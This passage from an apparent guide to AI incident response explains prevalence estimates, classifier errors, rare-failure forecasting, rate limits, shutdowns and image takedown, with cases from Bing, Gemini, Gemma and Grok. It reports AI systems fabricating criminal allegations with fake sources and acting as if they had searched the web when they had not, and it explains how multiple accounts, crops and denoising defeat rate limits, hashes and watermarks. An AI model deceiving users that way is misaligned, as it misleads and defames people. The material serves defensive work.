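Expected harmful outputs = outputs per hour × prevalence × hours until containment

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful. If an assistant gives five million answers an hour and one in 100,000 is harmful, it gives 50 harmful answers an hour. If the company needs 60 hours to notice and another 12 to stop them, the total is 50 × 72, or 3,600. Noticing after 12 hours would reduce the total to 1,200, even without improving the model.

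The hours start at the first harmful output, which may come well before the first alert. The formula also assumes that usage and prevalence stay constant. If either changes, as when Grok's image output rose about fourteenfold after New Year's Eve, the company has to calculate each hour's total separately and add them up.

An average failure rate across all outputs can hide a much higher rate among people at risk. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reports that, by OpenAI's October 2025 figures, more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. That figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT answered them badly. But if ChatGPT failed one in a thousand of them, more than a thousand people a week would get a harmful answer, and those answers would still be a tiny share of everything ChatGPT writes.

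### Estimating prevalence from a sample

Nobody can read five million answers an hour, so the company draws a random sample and has people check it. If reviewers find 20 harmful answers among 50,000, the estimated prevalence is 0.04 per cent. Allowing only for sampling error, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.024 to 0.062 per cent, or between 1,200 and 3,100 harmful answers an hour for the imaginary assistant.

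The same sample is almost useless at a prevalence of one in 100,000, because it would contain half a harmful answer on average, and about six samples in ten would contain none. If a random sample of *n* outputs contains no harmful ones, the true prevalence could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. (The same rule helps to determine how many clean tests a fix needs.) With 50,000 clean answers, the limit is six in 100,000, so the assistant could still be giving 300 harmful answers an hour. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, reviewers would need ten million answers to find about 100 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 per cent.

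A known cause makes the search much easier. Suppose the pharmacy still has all 200,000 conversations from the nine days, and 4,000 of them mention a child's dose. Reviewers check 400 of the 4,000 at random and find 60 wrong answers, or 15 per cent. That suggests about 600 wrong answers in total, with a range of 460 to 740. If they had drawn the 400 from all 200,000 conversations, they would have expected to find about one wrong answer. In *stratified sampling*, as this method is called, reviewers check a larger share of the conversations where harm is likely and allow for this when they calculate the total. The total is right only if the conversations they leave out are unaffected, so they should check some of those too.

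### When false alarms outnumber real cases

A classifier can check every output, but it will miss some harmful ones and flag some harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves alone. If a classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity checks a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful, it will flag about 90 harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones.

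| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

More than 99 per cent of the 10,089 flags are false alarms. A company that reported every flag as a harmful output would overstate the problem about a hundredfold, and a team that reviewed the flags in order of arrival would read around 112 for each real case.

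If the company knows the two error rates, it can correct the count with a formula that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

Prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.000089 ÷ 0.89, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.0001. But when the harm is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity makes the estimate badly wrong. If the company assumes a specificity of 99 per cent and the true figure is 98.9, the formula gives about 1,220 harmful outputs where there are 100. If the true figure is 99.1 per cent, the formula gives a negative number.

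The problem mostly disappears when the harm is common. If 40 per cent of the outputs had been harmful, the same classifier would have flagged 36.6 per cent, and a small error in the estimated specificity would hardly matter. A single AI classifier could therefore give a reasonable total for Grok, where around half of the images fell into the category, but would be a poor way to count failures that occur once in 10,000 outputs.

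For a rare harm, the better method is to have people check a random sample of the flagged outputs. If they checked 1,000 of the 10,089 flagged outputs, they would find about nine harmful ones, which implies roughly 90 among all those flagged. This estimate is a minimum because it leaves out the ten harmful outputs that the classifier missed, which are scattered among almost a million others.

False alarms also hide changes in the number of harmful outputs. If harmful outputs rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 in the million, flags would rise by only 8 per cent, from 10,089 to 10,890. An increase that small could easily be mistaken for the effect of heavier weekend use.

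Companies cannot assume that their classifiers have good sensitivity. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute in which a tester posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and wrote for 15 minutes about harming herself. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents to serious danger, but it sent no alert, and none came on other accounts after 30 minutes or even an hour. The classifier may have missed the messages, or it may have flagged them but a later step failed to send the alert.

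### Forecasting rare failures before release

The same arithmetic limits testing before release. A developer that tries 1,000 questions will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to predict such failures from a test too small to contain them.

In an ordinary test, evaluators ask the model each question once and record whether the answer is harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will answer it harmfully. A question that the model refuses 999 times may still get a dangerous answer on the thousandth. Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and the more questions users ask, the higher the largest of these probabilities will be.

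The method measures how quickly the highest risk rises as the number of questions grows. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. As powers of ten these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest in 10,000 has a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. The developer can predict this even if the test produced no harmful answers.

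Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They rank the ten highest scores from the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the number of questions it takes to find one that high. They then extend the line to the size of the deployment. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and holds if the scores follow a common pattern called a Gumbel distribution.

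The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 questions about each. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 questions would elicit the instructions. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

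A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 360 harmful outputs could then mean 36 or 3,600. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right 75 per cent of the time about whether at least one question would draw a harmful answer in more than half of attempts. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. The test questions came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

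Other researchers make rare answers easier to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers to a question, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. They can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. However, such estimates depend heavily on the questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the results varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts.

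Williams and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using real conversations. They take past ChatGPT conversations, have the unreleased model write the next answer, and count the harmful or deceptive answers. After release, they count such answers again in real use. Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

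Its worst prediction for that model was for answers in which ChatGPT used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2. For a service with five million answers an hour, that means 1,760 cases an hour instead of the predicted 85. The researchers trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. Rarity is harder to overcome, because a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million.

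### Grading severity

A count of cases doesn't measure how bad each one is. Software security teams rate severity with CVSS, which scores an attack's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but nobody attacked the pharmacy's chatbot, and it leaked nothing and stayed available. The incident would score 0 unless the assessor counted a wrong dose as damage to the integrity of information. In that case, a chatbot that misstated a football result in the same way would get the same base score as one that endangered children.

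Microsoft similarly compares wrong medical information with wrong trivia, and concludes that who is affected, and how, should count for more than traditional security measures. In its readiness guide, Microsoft adds the subject area, the nature of the content and the potential for misuse, and warns against relying on the number of records alone. These factors make sense but leave a lot to judgement, so two experienced teams could grade the same incident differently.

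China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted a guide to emergencies in generative AI services on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide sorts incidents into 10 categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists the factors that decide the grade: the importance of the AI service and data affected, the seriousness of business losses and the level of social harm. Incidents at Level 3 and above call for immediate reporting.

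Unlike CVSS, the guide counts harmful content as an incident even without an attacker, though its factors give more weight to harm that is large or public. The schoolteacher whom a search assistant confuses with a convicted fraudster may never get another job, but the case would probably rank low on every factor because the service still works, the company loses little money, and few people notice.

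Ranking incidents by volume can also give the opposite order from ranking them by severity. Suppose one developer supplies the models behind both the photo app and the pharmacy's chatbot, and hears about both problems on the same Saturday morning with one team on duty. The photo app is producing more than 800 nude pictures an hour, and nearly every one violates a real person. The chatbot is giving about three wrong doses an hour for children, most of whom will probably be fine. By volume alone, the photo app comes first by a wide margin.

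The team should nevertheless start with the pharmacy. A child who has had double doses since Thursday may be close to lasting injury, and a warning that morning could still prevent it. Switching off answers about doses might take minutes, and in each of those minutes the photo app would harm about 14 more people with a picture that they may never get fully removed. If the medicine has a wide safety margin, so that a double dose rarely does any harm, the team should start with the photo app instead. A pharmacist could tell them in one phone call whether the margin is that wide.

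## Stopping the output: rate limits, restrictions and shutdown

The pharmacy can switch off its chatbot's answers about doses before anyone knows about the misread table, which is why containment comes before diagnosis. Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. The photo app's responders have no intruder to watch, so they would gain nothing by waiting, and each hour of delay would add more than 800 nude pictures.

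Containment can destroy evidence. Engineers who replace a model or rewrite a filter may lose the settings that caused the harm, so somebody should first save the logs, the model version and the configuration. This usually takes minutes. If it would take hours, the team should contain the output without waiting and save what it can.

Microsoft divides its response into three stages. Within the first hour, the team tries to reduce the harm by blocking inputs known to cause it, applying filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for the broader pattern and extends the measures to thousands of related items, too many to handle by hand. Then it fixes the source, for instance by updating classifiers or adjusting the model. This last stage can take longer because the earlier measures limit the harm in the meantime.

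At the photo app, a responder might start by blocking the Portuguese and Turkish phrases that appear in the first complaints, but users will soon try other words. By the next day, software has grouped the weekend's requests by meaning and found the same request in 30 languages, so the team switches off all edits of people until engineers build a filter that works in every language. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs necessary in an emergency but useless as a permanent solution, because people adapt to them.

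The hour starts when the team learns of the problem. Containing the pharmacy's incident in one hour instead of twelve would prevent about 30 wrong doses, while noticing it a week earlier would prevent about 470.

### From blocking one user to withdrawing the model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has the fullest list of containment measures. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of the measures also suit smaller incidents. All of them work only if the company still controls access to the model.

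| Kind of measure | Examples | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | The photo app's owner bans people who asked for nude pictures | Banned users can open new accounts |
| Limiting frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications | The owner allows each account a few edits an hour | Harmful output continues, only more slowly |
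| Restricting capabilities or features | Filter outputs, reset long conversations, retrain the model to remove a dangerous skill | The pharmacy blocks any answer that contains a dose | Filters miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones |
| Restricting uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut the model off from the web or other software | The developer forbids operators to use the model for medical advice | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
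| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off, or bar its return until an independent review | The search company takes down all its summaries about people | Every lawful use stops too |

The measures run roughly from light to heavy, but a team need not use them in that order. Banning users would not help the pharmacy, whose customers have done nothing wrong. A team that doesn't yet know which outputs are affected does better to start with a wide restriction and narrow it. The pharmacy could switch off every answer about doses, then restore those for adults once someone has checked the adult table. X did the reverse with Grok, warning users first and blocking the edits themselves last.

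Later guidance has kept these five groups and focused on the preparation they require. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls for thresholds for when a company will act, supported by continuous logging and monitoring. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) adds that each measure needs a clear owner and a plan for its use. It found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time lacked detailed plans for incidents after release.

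Such plans may still be missing in much of the industry. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from companies, governments and civil society what AI security most needs. Incident response playbooks, which set out in advance who does what in a given kind of incident, ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

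### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps the number of requests or outputs allowed for a user, a feature or a whole system in a given period. One common method is the *token bucket*, which network engineers use to control internet traffic. The internet standard *General Characterization Parameters* (Shenker and Wroclawski, 1997) describes it with two numbers, a bucket depth *b* and a token rate *r*.

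The bucket holds at most *b* tokens. New tokens arrive at a steady rate of *r* an hour, and any that don't fit are lost. Each output costs one token, so a request that arrives when the bucket is empty gets nothing. Over *t* hours, a user can spend only the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which is at most *b*, and those that arrived since, which is at most *rt*. Therefore:

Outputs in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

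*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in a networking textbook, proves the same bound for data sent over a network. The capacity *b* sets the maximum burst size, and the refill rate *r* sets the long-run pace.

Suppose the photo app gives each account a bucket of five tokens and adds one every two hours. A user can make five pictures at once and then one every two hours, or at most 5 + 0.5 × 48 = 29 over a weekend. If 5,000 people made the 40,000 nude pictures, they averaged only eight each, and the limit would allow them up to 145,000 in total. It would stop the heaviest users but only delay some of the others.

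A determined user can also get round the limit by opening more accounts. With 200 accounts, they have 200 buckets, enough for 1,000 pictures at once and up to 5,800 over the weekend. In general, *N* accounts can produce *N*(*b* + *rt*) outputs, so a per-account limit is only as strong as the checks on who can open an account.

A single bucket for the whole system avoids this problem, because extra accounts add no tokens. With a capacity of 100 and a refill rate of 50 an hour, the app could make at most 100 + 50 × 48 = 2,500 edits of people over the weekend. That is a sixteenth of the number of nude pictures it made without a limit.

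That reduction would mostly affect lawful users. Suppose the app received 200,000 requests to edit pictures of people that weekend, and a fifth were for nude pictures. If it served 2,500 requests at random, it would still make about 500 nude pictures and would refuse nearly 99 per cent of the harmless requests. A script that claimed each token as soon as it became available could shut out everyone else. A limit per account would prevent one account from doing this, but the person with 200 accounts could still claim up to 100 tokens an hour and use up the shared supply.

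A network can delay excess traffic, drop it, or mark it and give it lower priority, and an AI service has similar options for requests over its rate limit. Delaying a request for a nude picture only postpones the harm, unless engineers fix the filter before the service processes the request. Refusing it is safer. The service could also mark it and send it to a stricter filter or a human reviewer.

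A team that introduces a limit during an incident should also start with empty buckets. If the photo app gave 5,000 accounts five tokens each, it would immediately permit another 25,000 pictures.

### When slowing the output is not enough

Rate limits work best when the harm grows with the number of outputs, as it does with scam messages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using them to slow the production of misinformation. With mass-produced images, a limit reduces the number of victims but does nothing for the people whose pictures still get through. If the limit cuts output from more than 800 pictures an hour to 50, the team can spend an hour working out what has gone wrong without adding hundreds of victims.

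If a single output can cause a disaster, almost any rate is too high. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the damage may already be done once a user has received workable instructions for making a pathogen. They recommend a filter that stops such text before it leaves the system, without waiting for a human decision.

A rate limit can make even a single dangerous output harder to obtain. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous question 999 times in 1,000. Someone who can ask it 10,000 times is almost certain to get an answer. If a limit allows only 29 attempts over a weekend, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. But someone with 200 accounts would have 5,800 attempts, which raises the chance back above 99 per cent.

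A rate limit would be pointless for the pharmacy because it would turn parents away at random and leave the same share of the remaining answers wrong. The pharmacy should stop its AI system from answering questions about doses and give parents a pharmacist's telephone number.

### Bing's conversation limits, February 2023

Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine, based on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. Within days, users reported hostile and emotional replies. Prakash (2023) recounts an exchange in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that it was talking to a journalist.

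On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and its reply) per conversation and 50 per day, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long conversations could confuse the model. Each new conversation started without the text of the last one. The daily cap was an ordinary rate limit, but the five-turn cap also prevented the long conversations in which the trouble arose.

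Microsoft played down the effect of the new limit by noting that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit was five turns, or ten messages, so it affected far more conversations than that. Microsoft also said that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns, but gave no number.

Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that users complained and Microsoft raised the limits slightly the following week. By the end of March the caps had reached 20 turns a conversation and 200 a day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Microsoft published no count of hostile replies before and after it imposed the limits, so it is unclear how much they helped. But they were easy to loosen in small steps, so Microsoft could watch for problems as it restored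 the service.

### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. About three weeks later, users were sharing pictures that showed historical figures as the wrong race. On 22 February, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that Google had paused the tool.

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show people of varied backgrounds, so that a request for football players wouldn't always produce one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where that variety was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google turned off only the generation of images of people, and promised to test it extensively before turning it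 back on.

Google's pause was a much blunter measure than Bing's caps. It stopped all the wrong pictures within Gemini, but it also took the feature away from people with a good reason to want a picture of a teacher or a vet. The pause lasted about six months, even though Google could describe the cause within a day. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, images of people returned first for subscribers and business customers, in an early English version. Google said it had improved the product and its tests, but it still did not support photorealistic images of identifiable people.

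Google may have found the pause easier because the feature was so new. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two earlier systems, which few other products relied on when their developers withdrew them. Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting abuse, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which invented scientific information, after three days.

### Gemma's removal from AI Studio, October 2025

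Gemma is a Google model that developers can download and run themselves. In autumn 2025, when asked whether US Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, it produced false criminal allegations against her, with links to news articles that did not exist.

VentureBeat reports that on 31 October Google announced it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, "to prevent confusion". Developers could still use the model through Google's API, though the headlines of eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* (2025) and the OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) suggest that Google withdrew it.

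Blackburn objected that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing to contain the problem. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Gemma had more than 200 million downloads, and developers had already built it into hundreds of products. Her objection is slightly overstated, since the removal did stop people from questioning Gemma on AI Studio, which anyone could do if they stated that they were a developer. But her main criticism is sound. Although Google could not recall downloaded copies, it still controlled the API and could have put a filter there.

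Blackburn also argued that Google knew how to prevent such answers, because Gemini did not invent allegations in response to the same question. Gemini's answer to one question is weak evidence about the whole model, but it suggests that Google should have tested whether Gemini's safeguards would work on Gemma's API.

### Who controls each measure

An operator, such as a pharmacy that runs a chatbot, can block a topic, add a filter or shut the chatbot down. The model's developer can cut off the pharmacy's access, restrict what the model does for every customer, or withdraw the model. If the outputs spread on a social network, the network can stop people from posting them, even if it has no control over the model.

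Cloud companies may also be able to trace who is running a harmful model and turn it off, since most large AI services run on computers rented from them. O'Brien and colleagues propose a direct line between cloud companies and law enforcement for this purpose. This approach could work even for a downloaded model, if someone runs it on a rented machine.

The party that notices the harm may not be the one that can stop it. A developer may see wrong doses in the traffic from the pharmacy but be unable to switch off that topic alone, so it would have to either cut off the whole chatbot or try to reach someone at the pharmacy on a Sunday. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to allow the developer to restrict access in an emergency and to bind partners that hold copies of the model. Contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service should make an exception for emergencies, or the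 developer may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon.

### Who gives the order

Microsoft recommends a single incident commander, who takes advice from specialists and makes the decisions. The commander does not need to know the most about the technology, as long as everyone knows who is in charge.

The commander may be asleep when an incident starts. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins giving unrelated answers at one in the morning. An automatic rule cuts off most access when more than 3 per cent of answers are unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the team on duty has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are in bed, so the team leader shuts the model down without asking them, as the company's plan allows.

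Some organisations spread this authority more widely. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to pause it, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues describe both arrangements but do not recommend a particular way for AI companies to divide authority.

The pharmacy case shows why many people should be able to order a small, reversible stop. The pharmacy's chatbot has about 19 conversations an hour about children's doses, and about three of them contain a wrong answer. If an employee hears one complaint and sees only a one-in-ten chance of a general fault, switching off those answers would make 19 parents an hour phone instead and would prevent, on average, 0.3 wrong doses an hour. That is fewer than 70 calls for each wrong dose prevented, which seems worthwhile as long as a pharmacist answers the phone, but it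 would be reckless to shut down a hospital's entire AI system on the same evidence.

Automatic rules act faster than staff, but they need a reliable signal. If false alarms hide a rise in harm, a rule sensitive enough to catch it would also shut down the service on busy weekends, when heavier use produces more false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high threshold for shutdown. Staff also need a way to intervene when the automatic system misses a problem.

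People must be willing to use the authority they have. Microsoft argues that an unnecessary alarm does little harm compared with the harm a late one can do, so companies should not punish staff for raising a concern that turns out to be unfounded.

### Rehearsal and the people who respond

O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff on the most likely or most damaging incidents. The training should also cover behaviour nobody has predicted, with general rules for judging severity, temporary measures to use during the investigation, and a list of people to call. The company should revise its plan when staff or technology change.

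A rehearsal can reveal faults that the written plan doesn't show. The employee on duty may lack permission to turn off the feature. The switch may turn it off on the website but not in the phone app, or the pharmacist's telephone line may be closed on Sundays. The team can then fix these faults before a parent needs to call.

There is little evidence that preparation speeds up a response to harmful AI output. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said preparation reduced red tape when the company repaired the Bing chatbot. This is a single account from an executive describing his own company. Still, a rehearsal takes few resources, and finding a broken switch in advance seems unlikely to make things worse.

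Microsoft warns that looking at violent or exploitative material has measurable psychological effects on responders, which build up over the days or weeks of a long incident. It advises managers to discuss this with the team before an incident, plan shift handovers, and offer coaching and peer support. Some teams use visual-spatial activities during breaks to reduce the effect of the images. Microsoft also suggests learning from content moderators, who have done this kind of work for longer.

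Exhaustion also affects decisions. Someone who has looked at abuse images for 14 hours is badly placed to judge whether a feature is safe to turn back on. Quick containment also helps here, because it leaves fewer images to review.

### The cost to lawful users and other businesses

Shutting down a model can also cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it may break products other companies have built on the model, which in some industries could cause serious economic damage or loss of life. Those companies may also move to a competitor and not return. VentureBeat saw the Gemma dispute as a warning to developers that a model they rely on can disappear.

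O'Brien and colleagues propose agreeing on a fallback in advance with customers whose work is critical to safety. The fallback might be an earlier version of the model, ordinary software or a human operator. Fallbacks don't always work. For example, a product that sends the model very long documents will fail if the replacement can handle only short ones. For some tasks, it may be wiser not to depend on the AI system.

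Another option is to keep the model running for approved customers and close it to everyone else. This protects an emergency service from losing its software overnight, but it assumes the approved customers are safe. In the scenario with the one o'clock failure, about 15 per cent of their requests still get unrelated answers after everyone else loses access. In another scenario, a company rejects this option because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

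Competition makes it harder to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that withdraws one loses money immediately and may lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the losses through a mutual insurance fund like those shipowners use. They also recommend refunds or credits for customers. Such payments are fair, but they make a shutdown more expensive, so the company should work out the cost before an incident.

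Limiting a feature to paying users raises a different objection, that the company is selling access to the harm. Critics said this when X did it with Grok. A paywall can still be useful as an emergency measure, because it can cut the number of users within minutes and makes it expensive to open 200 accounts. If the photo app's owner needed an hour to switch off the feature, an immediate paywall would be better than nothing for that hour.

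After that, the objection is right. The people in the pictures are no better off when the user who made them is a subscriber. The company now earns money from anyone who subscribes to keep making such pictures, and it has less reason to finish the repair. Google also brought back Gemini's images of people for subscribers first, but it had already changed the product and excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so its subscribers were testing a repaired feature.

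## Removing what has already spread

Switching off edits of people stops the photo app from making more nude pictures, but forty thousand already exist. Some are in users' galleries on the company's servers. Others are in group chats, on forums or on a colleague's phone, and can cause the person shown years of humiliation. *Takedown* means removing harmful material that someone has published or shared.

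Harmful pictures that have already spread can't be fixed with a patch, as faulty software can. Customers who install a patch for a photo viewer get rid of the faulty program, and they want to install it because the fault endangers them. Copies of a picture don't receive updates, and the people who keep them usually wanted them. The closest parallel in security is a data leak, where the stolen files are on other people's machines and no patch can retrieve them.

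### Starting from the generation logs

The photo app's log records what the app made, when, and for which account. The company can use the log to delete pictures from users' galleries and disable the links users shared. The company also has the original files to compare with copies elsewhere, so it could start looking for all forty thousand pictures on the first day. A social network has to wait for someone to complain about a picture or supply a reference to match it against.

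This fails if the company has already deleted the pictures or never stored them. The company can guard against this by saving a short digital fingerprint of every picture when the app makes it. Forty thousand fingerprints at 32 bytes each take up about 1.3 megabytes, and the company can use them to recognise copies without keeping the nude pictures. But neither the fingerprints nor the log would show who is in a picture or where a user sent it after downloading it.

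Logs help less with text. The pharmacy can correct a wrong dose in a parent's chat history, but a parent who has already read the wrong dose needs a warning. If an employer has retold the false story about the schoolteacher in an email, no software will reliably recognise the retelling.

### Matching copies by hash

Such a fingerprint is called a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a file. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* describes two kinds. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, shows whether two files are identical. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so anyone can avoid a match by cropping the picture or saving it at lower quality. A perceptual hash gives similar values for pictures that look alike.

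PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019, shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 pixels in shades of grey. It breaks the small picture into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and measures the strength of 256 of the broadest. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for the others. To compare two pictures, software counts the positions where their 256 digits differ. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 positions if the digits were random, and a common rule treats 31 or fewer differences as a match.

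Compression or a slight change of colour alters only a few digits of the hash, but a heavy crop, a rotation or a thick border alters so many that the software misses the copy. A site can raise the limit above 31 to catch more altered copies, but it will then flag more harmless pictures too. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* therefore suggests that people check a larger share of matches when a site sets its software to catch as many copies as possible, or when nobody has verified the hashes.

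AI also makes it easy to replace a picture that has been removed. When a site takes down a fake nude of a woman, the person who made it can ask another app for a new one from the same photo, with a different pose or background, and the old hash probably won't match it. Adding the original photo to the list wouldn't solve this, because it is often an ordinary selfie and sites would start flagging the woman's own posts.

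### Sharing hashes between companies

StopNCII.org, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults send hashes of their intimate images to many companies at once. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, a person selects a picture on their own device, and the software computes the hash there, so only the hash leaves the device. The person receives a case number and must keep both it and a PIN, because the service cannot recover them. Participating companies then search for matches and remove those that break their own rules on intimate image abuse.

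A StopNCII match does not guarantee removal because, according to SWGfL, the partner's moderators review it under the partner's own policy. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* shows that demand is large, but the number in its title does not measure how many copies partners found or removed. StopNCII uses perceptual hashes for photos but MD5 for videos, so trimming or recompressing a video prevents a match.

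Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out that StopNCII also can't help with a picture the victim has no copy of, or with a site that has not joined. The article says the service does not work for AI-generated images, but SWGfL's chief executive, David Wright, said in an announcement by Ofcom (2026) that people can use it for AI deepfakes.

The need for a copy of an image to create its hash is a serious problem with AI images. A woman may hear from a friend that a fake nude of her exists but never see it herself, while the company whose app made it may still have the file. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, advises platforms to consider sharing the hashes of intimate images they remove. Platforms can send hashes of adults' images to StopNCII and hashes of minors' images to a similar service run by the National Center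 for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

An AI company could do the same with hashes from its own logs, so that the people shown would not have to find the pictures first. It would need to have the hashes checked, because one wrong entry could block a lawful picture on many sites. Even so, this is probably the most useful thing an AI company can do once its pictures have left its servers.

### Watermarks and provenance data

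If the log is gone, a mark in the picture or its file may still show where the picture came from. *Provenance data* is a signed record attached to the file that names the tool that made or edited it. A *watermark* is an invisible pattern in the pixels that software can detect. Sites could check nude pictures uploaded since that weekend for the photo app's mark and send any that have it to a reviewer first.

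A screenshot doesn't include the record attached to the original file, and many sites remove that record when someone uploads the file. A pixel watermark survives ordinary compression better, but users can often erase it by adding noise to the picture and using another image model to remove the noise. Most marks identify only the tool, so they don't show whether the person in the picture consented. The company also has to add marks before an incident, because it can't mark pictures that users have already downloaded.

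### Posts, links and search results

Deleting a post may leave the image online. Sites often store the image file separately, at its own web address, and keep temporary copies on servers around the world to make pages load faster. This may be why many Grok images stayed viewable after X removed the posts. The team needs to delete the file, clear the temporary copies, disable every shared link, and then open the old addresses to check that nothing loads.

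The company that runs the AI system has to ask other companies to remove copies from their sites. A search engine can drop a page from its results, which makes an image on it much harder to find, but the page still works for anyone who has the address. Some sites exist to publish such material and ignore removal requests. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized several web domains used to publish forged nude and sexual images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a domain makes the site unreachable at that address, but an operator who still has the files can publish them at another.

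The people in the pictures still do much of the searching. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a campaigner describes women who feel they must search the internet for pictures of themselves. Ofcom replies that under its new guidance they need to report an image only once. One report is enough only on sites that check the shared hashes, and only while the copies stay similar enough to match.

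### Forty-eight hours

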